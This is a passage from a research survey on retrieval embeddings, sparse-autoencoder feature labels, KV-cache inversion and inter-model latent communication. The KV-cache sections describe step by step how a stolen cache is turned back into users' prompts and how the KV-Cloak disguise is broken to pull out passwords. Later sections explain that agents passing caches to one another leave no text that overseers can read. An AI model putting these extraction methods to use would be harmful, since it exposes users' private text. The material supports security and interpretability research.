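| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 76% |

Further down the table, the reconstruction matches the retriever more closely, but the features are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues wrote their labels for the $k=32$ version, which has the most coherent features but loses a fifth of the search quality, so the labels don't cover whatever accounts for that loss.

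They then asked six graduate students to use the labels. Given the features of one passage, the students picked it out from among ten with 94 percent accuracy, but the other nine were random, so knowing the topic would usually have been enough. In a harder task, the students saw a query, two passages and their labelled features, and said which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right 90 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Park and colleagues do not report how well people do without the features, and a reader can often guess which passage a good search engine would prefer. The most convincing version paired an irrelevant passage that SimLM had retrieved with the correct passage it had missed. The students were right 92 percent of the time, even though judging by relevance would give the wrong answer.

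For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM left the correct passage, on viruses needing a living host, out of its top thousand results and put a passage on how multicellular organisms defend themselves near the top. To explain the error, Park and colleagues point to a feature labelled "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle", which the query shares with the wrong passage and not with the right one. However, multiplying the query's and passage's printed activations for each shared feature and adding the products gives about 34.5 for the right passage and 29.4 for the wrong one, so the listed features don't reproduce SimLM's ranking. This calculation is only approximate, because the printed values include a weight for rarity that SimLM doesn't use and the lists include only the strongest features.

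The algebra gives a reason. The score between two reconstructed embeddings is, before dividing by their lengths,

$$\hat q\cdot\hat d=\sum_i\sum_j z_i(q)\,z_j(d)\,(w_i\cdot w_j)+\text{terms involving } b$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A list of shared features covers only the terms with $i=j$. With 32 active features on each side there are 1,024 pairs, at most 32 of which match a feature with itself, and the rest vanish only if the directions are exactly perpendicular. With more features than dimensions they can't all be. The reconstruction error adds a further part that no feature accounts for.

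Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, address a different problem, that labels often describe what kind of document a record is and miss what it is about. Their baseline autoencoder explained a match between a question on Marx's account of profit and a passage on surplus value with the labels "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". For more specific labels, they had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each of 11,796 documents. They then trained three small networks to predict the embeddings of those texts from the document's own embedding. They took the features from one autoencoder trained on queries, documents and the generated texts together. Its reconstruction error was lower than the baseline's at every sparsity level from 16 to 512 active features, and the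 Marx passage now matched on "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

That feature, however, was inactive in the original embedding and active only in a predicted view. Since the retriever scores the original embedding, the label might describe something that played no part in the match. Cai and colleagues tested this by removing the original document embedding's components along the selected features' directions. Similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, and by more than when they removed the same number of baseline features. Keeping only the components along the selected features' directions raised similarity. Features that were active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect.

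This is good evidence that the selected directions, as a set, lie where the two embeddings agree. It is weaker evidence that their labels are accurate. The method selects directions because the query activates them, so removing them from the document would almost certainly lower the score, and shuffling the labels would not change the result. A separate test evaluated the labels by having a language model use each one to distinguish texts that activate the direction from texts that don't. The model did better with Xetrieval's labels than with the baseline's or those of an untrained autoencoder. However, the same model, Qwen3-32B, had also written the labels.

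### A vocabulary inside the encoder

If features behave like words, a classical keyword index should be able to use them. Park and colleagues built such an index from their features, and it reached an MRR@10 of 0.343 in 0.57 GB, or 0.368 in 1.27 GB, where SimLM's own embeddings reached 0.411 in 26 GB. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, make a stronger claim, that retrieval encoders contain a vocabulary which is trivial to extract and ready for BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula of classical search engines:

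$$\text{score}=\sum_{t}u_t\cdot\frac{(1+k_1)\,f_t}{k_1K+f_t}$$

The sum runs over the words of the query. Here $f_t$ is how often word $t$ occurs in the document, the weight $u_t$ is larger for rarer words, $k_1$ sets how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and $K$ grows with the document's length.

Clavié and colleagues replace words with learned features. They run ordinary web text through a frozen encoder and train an autoencoder with 32,768 features on the vector for each token, allowing 16 active features per token. To index a document, they sum each feature's activations over the document's tokens and use the square root of the sum in place of $f_t$. Training takes under two hours on one GPU and uses no queries paired with correct answers. Some features activate on a single word, such as "bridge". Another activates on "buy", "bought" and "purchase", and broader ones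 activate on anything related to archaeology.

The table compares each encoder's normal scoring with BM25 over its features. The BEIR columns give the average NDCG@10 over 15 retrieval datasets. The LIMIT columns give the share of correct records in the top 20 on a benchmark designed to defeat single-vector search.

| Encoder | BEIR, normal scoring | BEIR, features with BM25 | LIMIT, normal scoring | LIMIT, features with BM25 |
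|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (one vector per passage) | 0.415 | 0.474 | 0.027 | 0.510 |
| Nomic (one vector per passage) | 0.521 | 0.526 | not reported | not reported |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| BERT (no retrieval training) | not reported | 0.245 | not reported | not reported |

BM25 over plain words scores 0.419 on BEIR and 0.949 on LIMIT. On BEIR, the gain is clear for Contriever, an older encoder, but almost zero for the stronger Nomic. BERT's low score suggests that retrieval training creates, or at least sharpens, the vocabulary. On LIMIT, Contriever's recall rose about 19-fold. *Latent Terms* reports an increase of over 25-fold in its text, but its table does not support that figure.

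BM25 works here because the features are distributed somewhat like words, though too many of them are very common. In natural language, the $r$-th most common word appears about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one, and BM25's weights assume a roughly similar distribution. When Clavié and colleagues scored the same features with a plain dot product instead of BM25, average quality on five datasets fell from 0.582 to 0.381.

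The claim is more limited for a vector store, because the method reads one vector per token from the encoder's last layer, whereas Contriever and Nomic store a single vector for the whole passage. The vocabulary is in the encoder, so someone who has only the stored vectors cannot extract it this way. They would need to run the source text through the encoder again, and anyone who has the source text can already read the record. The keyword index of Park and colleagues is closer evidence about stored vectors, but it lost quality compared with the original embeddings. Clavié and colleagues also point out that Park and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection.

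### How far to trust the labels

A label describes a feature's strongest examples, so it may not fit a record in which the feature is only weakly active. Some features have no single meaning. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained 12,288 features on embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, and one of them activates for the football club Ajax, a warship called Ajax and the Greek hero. They let the labelling model answer "Unlabelable" when the sentences had nothing in common, a sensible precaution for the other recipes too. They report that most features received a label, but they had first filtered out features whose directions overlapped too much with others, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole dictionary.

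Different features can also have the same label. In the pathogen example, the query activates feature 4166 and the wrong passage activates feature 8306, and both are labelled "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, anyone comparing the labels would wrongly conclude that the query and the passage share a feature.

A more serious problem is that the most readable explanation may leave out the largest part of the vector. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with an activation of 4.94, while "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" had 0.90. Park and colleagues multiply activations by a rarity weight before showing them to people, which reduces the first to zero and raises the second to 5.80. This is defensible, since a feature that is active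 in almost every passage does little to distinguish them. But the retriever doesn't apply this weight, and a very common feature can still affect the ranking if its strength varies between passages.

The dictionaries also transfer imperfectly to new kinds of text. When Park and colleagues used the autoencoder trained on MS MARCO to reconstruct embeddings of COVID-19 research papers, with $k=32$, the reconstructions kept 83 percent of the MRR@10 and 79 percent of the recall in the top thousand. They list incompleteness and dependence on the training data among the method's known weaknesses, and Cai and colleagues expect a new language or specialised field to need a new dictionary. It is also unclear whether two dictionaries trained on the same embeddings would contain the same features. Clavié and colleagues could have checked this, since they trained every autoencoder five times from different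 random starts, but they averaged the search scores and did not compare the features.

If the labels were correct and complete, changing a feature should change the search results in the way its label suggests. The evidence is mixed. Shin and Kim set the feature "Jumping Activities" to zero in a query about a record for the longest jump. Most of the new results were about records in other events, as expected. But a sentence naming Mike Powell as the world record holder in the long jump stayed in fourth place, with a slightly higher similarity than before, so the query's embedding evidently still contained some information about jumping. They show a handful of such cases and no overall measurement. The edited query is also a reconstruction, and they don't describe comparing it with an unedited reconstruction, which would show how much of the change came from the feature.

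Query expansion adds generated text to a query before searching, which sometimes helps and sometimes does harm. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on standard benchmarks in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a retriever, took 2,000 queries that expansion had improved, and ranked features by how strongly and consistently expansion changed them. GPT-5.5 proposed labels for the top 1,000 features, and three people corrected the labels. One of the six permitted types was "Polysemantic", for features with mixed or unstable meanings. In the early layers, most of the features concerned wording and the form of the expected answer, while in later layers more of them concerned entities and the purpose of the search.

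They then added one fixed vector, built from the selected features, to every unexpanded query. With the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, NDCG@10 (here on a scale of 0 to 100) rose by 0.03 points on MS MARCO and by 0.6 on the TREC 2019 benchmark. Using randomly chosen features or reversing the vector lowered the score slightly on all four benchmarks, so the selected features shift queries in a helpful direction. But one kind of text expansion had raised the TREC 2019 score by 6.4 points. Even when the vector was applied in the late layers, where it worked best, the shift it caused in the final embedding had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the shift caused by expansion. The labelled features therefore capture a small part of what expansion does. Some may also simply mark a longer query, because Dong and colleagues chose them by comparing original queries with helpful expansions, rather than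 helpful expansions with harmful ones.

Dong and colleagues' reconstructions preserved almost all search quality, with MRR@10 falling from 30.49 to 30.43 at an error of 0.096, whereas Park and colleagues' reconstructions lost a tenth of it at a similar error. A likely reason is that Dong and colleagues only reordered a thousand candidates that a keyword search had already found, which is easier than searching millions of passages.

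### Records that a query cannot fetch

Some retrieval failures come from the fixed length of the embedding rather than from labels or training. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that for any fixed length, there are combinations of records that no query vector can return together as its top results.

The scores form a matrix with one row per query and one column per record. Each score is a dot product of two vectors of length $d$, so the matrix has rank at most $d$. A query returns exactly the right records only if some cutoff separates their scores from the lower scores of all the others. Subtracting each row's cutoff from that row raises the rank by at most one and leaves positive entries for the records that should be returned and negative entries for the rest. Embeddings of length $d$ can therefore work only if some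 matrix of rank at most $d+1$ has this sign pattern. The smallest rank that can produce a given sign pattern is called its sign-rank. When the sign-rank exceeds $d+1$, no encoder with embeddings of length $d$ can get every query right.

If each embedding were a vector of two numbers with length 1, all records would lie on a circle, and the two records closest to any query would always be next to each other. With 100 records, a search for the top two could therefore return only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs. More dimensions allow many more combinations.

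An individual record can also be unreachable, depending on the scoring rule. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes "hidden" documents that cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query vector. For example, if records at (1, 0), (0, 1) and the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) are scored by plain dot product, the midpoint's score is always the average of the other two, so it can never beat both. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing each vector by its length. The midpoint becomes (0.71, 0.71), and a query in that direction scores 1 with it and 0.71 with the others. Under cosine similarity, every record whose direction is unique ranks first for at least one query vector, its own embedding. For a memory store, though, it matters more whether anyone would type a question that lands near that vector.

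Researchers dispute how much the theoretical limit matters in practice. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to show its effect on simple queries, and the best single-vector models find under 10 percent of the correct records in their top 20. But *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* points out that the theory does not imply that LIMIT itself needs long embeddings. According to *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), embeddings can reach the widest achievable gap between right and wrong records at a length that grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. This holds for the best possible embeddings, which training may not find. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) attributes the trouble to training, because encoders often do far worse on realistic benchmarks than the positions of their document embeddings would allow. Contriever's result on LIMIT fits this view,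 since features from its token vectors found half of the records that its pooled vectors missed almost entirely.

In a memory store, the likelier problem is therefore a record that some vector could retrieve but ordinary questions don't. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found blind spots of this kind for particular entities in off-the-shelf retrievers and showed that lightweight probes can predict them. An auditor can do a cruder check without interpretability by writing several plausible questions for each record, running them, and listing the records that never reach the top ten. The list depends on the quality of the questions, and it goes out of date because every record added later competes for the same ten places.

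## Cached key-value states

A KV cache holds vastly more numbers per word than an embedding does, so recovering the words from it is easier.

### Writing, reusing and moving a cache

*ResKV* (2026) describes two phases in which serving software fills a cache. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values of all its tokens. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token adds a key and a value at every layer.

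LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers and caches 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token in each layer. Each token therefore takes up 32 × 2,048 = 65,536 numbers, or 128 KiB at 16 bits per number, and a conversation of 8,192 tokens fills 1 GiB. Storing the token itself takes only 17 bits, since the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so the cache is some 60,000 times larger than the text it was computed from.

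Two requests that begin with the same words produce the same entries for those words, because an entry never depends on later tokens. A provider can therefore prefill a long system prompt or reference document once and reuse the cache for every request that starts with it. Changing an early token alters the entries of all later tokens at every layer beyond the first, so reuse normally requires an identical opening.

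Graphics processors have little memory, so servers move idle caches to ordinary memory, disk or a storage pool that several machines share. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that services usually encrypt their traffic with the user but almost always move and store caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes would slow every answer. Some services run the model inside protected hardware so that the cloud operator can't see users' text. According to Luo and colleagues, even these services deliberately keep the cache outside the protected area when they need high throughput.

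### Getting the words back

Luo and colleagues consider someone who holds a stolen cache and the model's weights, and they try to recover the prompt in three ways. The simplest is algebra. A layer computes the key at position $i$ by multiplying the token's hidden state $x_i$ (the vector that enters the layer) by a weight matrix and applying a rotation $R_i$ that encodes the position. Anyone who knows the weights can try to undo both steps:

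$$k_i=x_iW_k^\top R_i,\qquad x_i=k_iR_i^{-1}(W_k^\top)^{-1}$$

At the first layer, $x_i$ comes from the model's table of token embeddings, so the attacker only has to look it up. On LLaMA-7B, an older model, this attack recovered prompts perfectly.

The second formula needs a square, invertible matrix. Newer models save memory by making keys and values shorter than hidden states, so different hidden states can produce the same key. The method recovered almost nothing on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the small LLaMA-3.2-1B was an exception. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the high rank of its key matrix relative to its hidden states, but the published dimensions of the two models give the same ratio, so this explanation is doubtful.

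The algebra is also less useful at deeper layers. On LLaMA-7B, it still yields the hidden state that entered a middle layer, but attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens, and there is no table in which to look up such a vector.

Matching avoids both problems because it only runs the model forwards:

1. The attacker starts with the tokens recovered so far and lets a local copy of the model rank the possible next tokens by probability.
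2. The copy computes the cache entry that each candidate would produce, in batches of 256.
3. The attacker measures how far each of these entries is from the stolen one. Wrong tokens give a bell curve of distances, and the right token is much closer.
4. The attacker accepts the outlier, adds it to the recovered text and moves on to the next position.

The attack's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold for accepting a candidate token. Luo and colleagues first accepted any candidate whose distance was more than three standard deviations below the batch average. A wrong token passes that test only 0.13 percent of the time, but if the right token is the 64th tested, the chance of reaching it without accepting a wrong one is about 92 percent. At that rate, fewer than a fifth of 20-token prompts would be recovered without error. Attackers can choose a better threshold by first running known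 text through the model and measuring the resulting distances.

The table gives results for 1,000 real chat prompts, scored with BERTScore from 0 to 1. The matching columns use the tuned threshold. For the last column, the attacker appended "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and let a copy of the model continue the text.

| Model attacked | Attacker's weights | Algebra, first layer | Matching, first layer | Matching, middle layer | Matching, last layer | Asking the model |
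|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | The same | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.765 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | The same | 0.071 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same | 0.229 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.422 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled | The model before fine-tuning | 0.083 | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.610 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B, trained separately | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.087 |

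With the right weights, any single layer of the cache is enough for matching. Fine-tuning degrades matching most in the middle layers. Weights from a separate training run don't work, even when the two models have the same layout, as in the last row of the table. Asking the model what the cache contains takes little compute and gives the gist, but the answer can be misleading, as with any verbaliser.

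### The one-to-one theorem

Matching works only if different texts leave different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost surely do. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the hidden state at the last token of text $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$, then with probability one

$$s\neq s'\;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta)$$

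for all texts up to the model's maximum length. The proof takes two different texts and considers the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. A function built from such operations is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of the weights has no chance of landing on it. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two texts, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in which an attention head copies the first token where the texts differ. There are only finitely many texts, so the result extends to all pairs at once. A step of gradient descent can bend and stretch the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume onto one of these thin sets,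 so training preserves the property.

The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer (where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens), smooth activation functions such as GELU, weights that start from a continuous random distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could deliberately break the guarantee, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds, and it guarantees only that two states differ, not that the difference is large enough to measure. Experiments are needed to determine whether the difference is usable in practice.

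Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 texts in each of several models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions, which they defined as two states less than one millionth apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts with the closest states, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs.

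Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SIPIT, resembles Luo and colleagues' matching but works on hidden states. At each position it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state, using gradients to decide which to try next. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, it needs at most $T|V|$ tries. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 texts tested, each 20 tokens long and a tenth of them random strings. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. The algorithm requires the state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave extracting the text efficiently from that state to future work.

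The theorem concerns hidden states, but a cache holds keys and values. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports recomputing the stored keys and values from the hidden states entering each layer, in both full-precision and 4-bit models, so a cache contains no information that the hidden states lack. The hidden states may still contain information that the cache lacks, because each key and value in LLaMA-3.1-8B is a lower-dimensional projection of a hidden state. The direct evidence for caches therefore comes from the matching experiments.

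Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a slower search on GPT-2 that makes errors easier to detect. It adjusts a free vector until the model's last-layer state matches the target, then finds the nearest real tokens and checks them, rather than testing tokens one by one from the start. With 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token web texts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to roughly 84 percent, and also increasing the candidates to 10,000, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, raised it to 97.5 percent. Most of the failures were common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. On the same texts, SIPIT recovered everything and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method took at least 17.8.

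The slower search makes wrong tokens detectable. When Słowikowski and Majewski fed each chosen token back through the model, the accumulated error stayed around $10^{-11}$ for correct recoveries and ended about ten orders of magnitude higher for incorrect ones. As with embeddings, an auditor could use this check to confirm a recovered prompt.

### What the recovered words leave out

The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, yet its states identify their texts as reliably as a trained model's do. Recovering the text from a model's states is therefore no evidence that anyone understands what the model computed from it.

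Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something in a hidden state, the information can't be missing. This is true of the input text, but researchers usually use probes to look for something the model may have inferred from the text, such as whether the user is a child. The hidden state can preserve the words whether or not the model made that inference.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) shows that cached entries for the same words can have different effects. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered 58.4 percent of questions correctly when it read only the question, and 63.4 percent when it first read some worked examples. When it read the examples and the question, but the software then deleted the examples' entries and kept only the question's, accuracy was 62.3 percent. The question's entries therefore carried most of the benefit of the examples, though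 they covered the same tokens and took up the same space as when the model read the question alone. Someone who knew only which question the entries covered could not tell that they made the model better at answering it.

### Eviction, merging, rounding and editing

Recovery by matching assumes that the stored entries are the ones the model originally computed, but servers often change them to save memory. Eviction deletes entries that seem unimportant, typically those that receive little attention. This disrupts matching because later entries still depend on the missing token. To test the next position at a deeper layer, the attacker would have to guess two tokens together, or about 16 billion combinations for a vocabulary of 128,000. In the first layer, each value depends on only one token, so the remaining tokens can still be identified separately. Luo and colleagues argue that recovery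 by asking the model still works after eviction because the remaining entries usually preserve the general meaning.

Eviction also changes what the reader model does. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) separates the loss into two quantities, the content $o_E$ that the evicted entries would have contributed and their attention mass $\rho$ relative to the entries that remain. If $o_S$ is the output computed from the remaining entries alone, the full output would have been

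$$o=\frac{o_S+\rho\,o_E}{1+\rho}$$

A method can estimate both quantities and restore much of the output without recovering any of the text. If it doesn't, *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that some instructions in a prompt can degrade faster than others, so that the model silently ignores part of what it was told. Even a perfect log of the prompt would then mislead an auditor, because it would show an instruction that no longer has any effect.

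Merging combines several cache entries into one. CentroidKV, a method described in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, replaces similar entries with their weighted average and adds the logarithm of the number of merged entries to the attention score. Since $e^{s+\log n}=n\,e^{s}$, an average of $n$ entries has the same weight in the softmax as $n$ separate entries with score $s$. The reader model loses little, but the averaged vector does not correspond to any single token.

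Rounding hinders recovery less. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the text if the error at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. In tests, it recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. These tests did not round the stored states, however. Rounding the cache adds an error that the attacker can't reproduce by running the same model, and the proof allows only a small error at the first layer, where candidate states are close together.

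Editing a cache puts numbers in it that no text would have produced. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) describes Orthogonal BackFill, which evicts most of a prompt's entries, computes one vector that summarises what the deleted values contained beyond the remaining ones, and adds it to all the remaining values. The keys don't change, so an observer might still use them to match the remaining entries to text. Caches can also be trained by gradient descent, in which case there is no source text to recover. In hybrid models, a recurrent state beside the cache holds part of the memory.

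### A disguised cache

Luo and colleagues proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, that disguises cached entries before they leave the processor. It splits the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and stores each block of values $V$ as

$$C=SP(VM+A)$$

where $S$ and $M$ are secret matrices, $A$ adds a secret marker to one row, and $P$ shuffles the rows into a new random order for every block. The server can undo all this exactly, so the model's answers barely change, and Luo and colleagues report a delay that was mostly under 1 percent. They found that the disguise reduced their own attacks to random noise. Much of the claimed protection comes from the shuffle, since 16 rows can go in about 2 × 10¹³ orders.

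Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke Luo and colleagues' scheme by sending a prompt that repeats one token hundreds of times. The first layer's value vector depends only on the token, so all 16 rows of a block are identical and shuffling them only moves the marker among 16 possible positions. The attacker collects all 16 versions, which takes about 54 blocks on average, and subtracts one from another. This cancels the repeated row and leaves the marker and the columns of $S$. The attacker then uses the known value of the repeated token to find $M$, and can now remove the disguise from other people's blocks and look up each row in a table of first-layer values for the whole vocabulary. Luo and colleagues had noticed that a run of identical tokens makes the shuffle useless, but their marker did not fix this.

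The attack recovered every token in 3,000 real user prompts across eleven models. It doesn't recover the order of the tokens within a block, so Yi and colleagues had a language model guess it. On 602 prompts, the embeddings of the guessed and original texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, which is better evidence that the texts had the same meaning than that they had the same wording. Even without the order, the tokens were enough to pick the right password, card number or similar secret out of 100 candidates in 97.5 percent of synthetic cases.

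The attacker must read protected blocks from both their own requests and the victim's, and the server must have used the same secrets for both. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services meet these conditions. When they changed the secrets between calibration and attack, recovery dropped to 0.4 percent. So KV-Cloak might still protect a service that changes its secrets often, but not in the form its designers tested. Yi and colleagues recommend ordinary authenticated encryption, which Luo and colleagues rejected as too slow.

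### Caches as messages between models

Some systems pass a cache from one model to another instead of a written message. In Cache-to-Cache, a method by Fu and colleagues, one model (the sharer) helps another (the receiver) with a question that both have read. A small network combines their caches layer by layer and adds the result to the receiver's own. The models' weights stay frozen, and the network learns only from how well the receiver predicts the correct answers.

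Fu and colleagues report average accuracy 6.4 to 14.2 percent higher than either model alone, and about 3.1 to 5.4 percent higher than when the sharer wrote out an analysis for the receiver. In one timed example, the written exchange took 1,596 milliseconds and the cache exchange took 445, because writing the analysis was by far the slowest step. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports gains from interpolating between the caches of two models, without a trained network. The method requires caches of the same dimensions, and the tests used only Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer.

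LatentMAS, the system introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), goes further and removes written messages between agents. In the version that Li and colleagues study, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and judge, and only the judge writes text. Each of the other three uses its last hidden state as its next input, instead of choosing a token, and then passes on its entire cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* includes a theorem that receiving the cache is equivalent to receiving the sender's outputs directly.

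How much an observer can recover depends on what went into the cache. With Cache-to-Cache, matching on the sharer's cache would return the question, which the receiver already had, and nothing about what the sharer contributed. In LatentMAS, only the entries for each agent's prompt have source text. The entries for its reasoning were computed from vectors that need not correspond to any token, so matching, which tries tokens from the vocabulary, has no text to recover. The observer could load the planner's cache into a copy of the model and ask for the plan in words, but would have no original text to check the answer against. *KVMARK* (2026) describes LCGuard, a method that alters caches before sending them so that others can recover less of an agent's private input.

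An observer can still test whether a message's content matters by replacing it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave the sender in LatentMAS a newly invented list of four names with a code word for each, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache made from an irrelevant list, it scored about 24 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. When it received the cache of a different question, about 64 percent of its answers fitted that other question's list, so it was evidently using the content.

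Results differed on standard benchmarks. LatentMAS claims an average gain of 2.8 percent over written messages. On grade-school maths and science questions, swapping in another question's cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points. On a medical exam, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so most of the benefit there came from receiving any well-formed cache, whatever its content. Cheng and colleagues also found that Cache-to-Cache's released network did not transfer private facts. This is weak evidence against Cache-to-Cache's reported gains, because the network was trained on cases where both models read the same text.

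*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports less consistent results from the same kind of swap in LatentMAS. With Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths questions, adding the message lowered accuracy by 1 point. Using another question's message lowered it by 6.2 points, and using the question's own message recovered 5.2 of those points. With the larger Qwen3-8B, both effects reversed direction. These comparisons used only 100 and 60 questions, while Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions in each of five runs, so the smaller effect Cheng and colleagues found is more credible for grade-school maths. On harder maths problems, the message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, of which 8.3 remained when the message came from another problem.

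Li and colleagues compressed the cache by passing on only 10 to 20 percent of each agent's prompt entries, edited as described above. Accuracy fell from 89.0 to 87.5 percent on grade-school maths and from 39.3 to 34.0 percent on graduate-level science questions, but rose slightly on one of two coding benchmarks. They suggest deletion may remove distracting context in coding tasks, but have not tested this.

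## Compacted session summaries, readable and encrypted

A KV cache grows with every token, and a long agent session eventually produces more tokens than the model's context window can hold. At each step the software sends the model the whole history so far, including every file the agent has opened and the output of every command it has run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could run hundreds of commands in answer to a single message. Response quality also declines as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, so there is reason to shorten the history before the window is full. Compaction replaces the older part of the history with something shorter, and the model continues from that.

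### How a session continues after compaction

The version in Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, has four steps:

1. The server counts the input tokens of each request and starts a compaction when they exceed a threshold, 150,000 by default.
2. It asks the model to summarise the transcript so that the model can carry on without it, and to include the current state, the next steps and anything it has learned.
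3. It puts the summary in a "compaction block", and the model continues its answer from there.
4. On the next turn, the application sends the block back with the new message, and the server drops everything that came before the block.

The summary is ordinary text, so the application can show it to the user. Developers can also replace the summarising instructions with their own.

Other products differ mainly in the threshold and in what they keep word for word. Coding agents usually compact when the context window is 90 to 95 percent full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In OpenCode, an open-source agent they studied, the new context contains only the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. Anthropic now also lets an application keep the last few turns verbatim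 and summarise only the older ones. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, the GPT models that Salle and colleagues tested compacted 15 to 28 times per run, so most of their summaries were partly summaries of earlier ones.

### OpenAI's encrypted item

Codex originally worked in much the same way. The user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and the summary became the new input. Daniel Vaughan's *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026) explains that Codex still writes a plain-text summary when it runs on other companies' models. With OpenAI's own models, it sends the history to a server that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, said that the list keeps all user messages verbatim. The encrypted item replaces the model's replies,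 tool calls, tool results and reasoning. To start the next turn, the application sends back the whole list with the new message, and the server decrypts the item for the model.

It is unclear from OpenAI's descriptions whether the encrypted content is text. OpenAI's *Compaction* guide describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Both phrases suggest vectors. But the API specification, as reproduced in the documentation of ExOpenAI, an unofficial client library, defines the field as "The encrypted content of the compaction summary". The sample response in another library, OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI, includes the opening of a prompt that asks for a "context checkpoint compaction", followed by the placeholder "encrypted-summary". A later version of OpenAI's guide also refers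 to the model producing "the summary", and adds that automatic compaction saves some of the agent's tool definitions inside the item. This wording suggests text, though an engineer might also call a block of vectors a summary.

The specification limits the encrypted string to 10,485,760 characters, or about 7.5 MiB of data if it uses the common base64 encoding. LLaMA-3.1-8B's cache would fill that after 60 tokens, so the item can't be the full cache of a long session unless OpenAI's models store far less per token. The same space would hold over 900 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or nearly two million tokens of text, so the limit allows either a written summary or a set of compression tokens.

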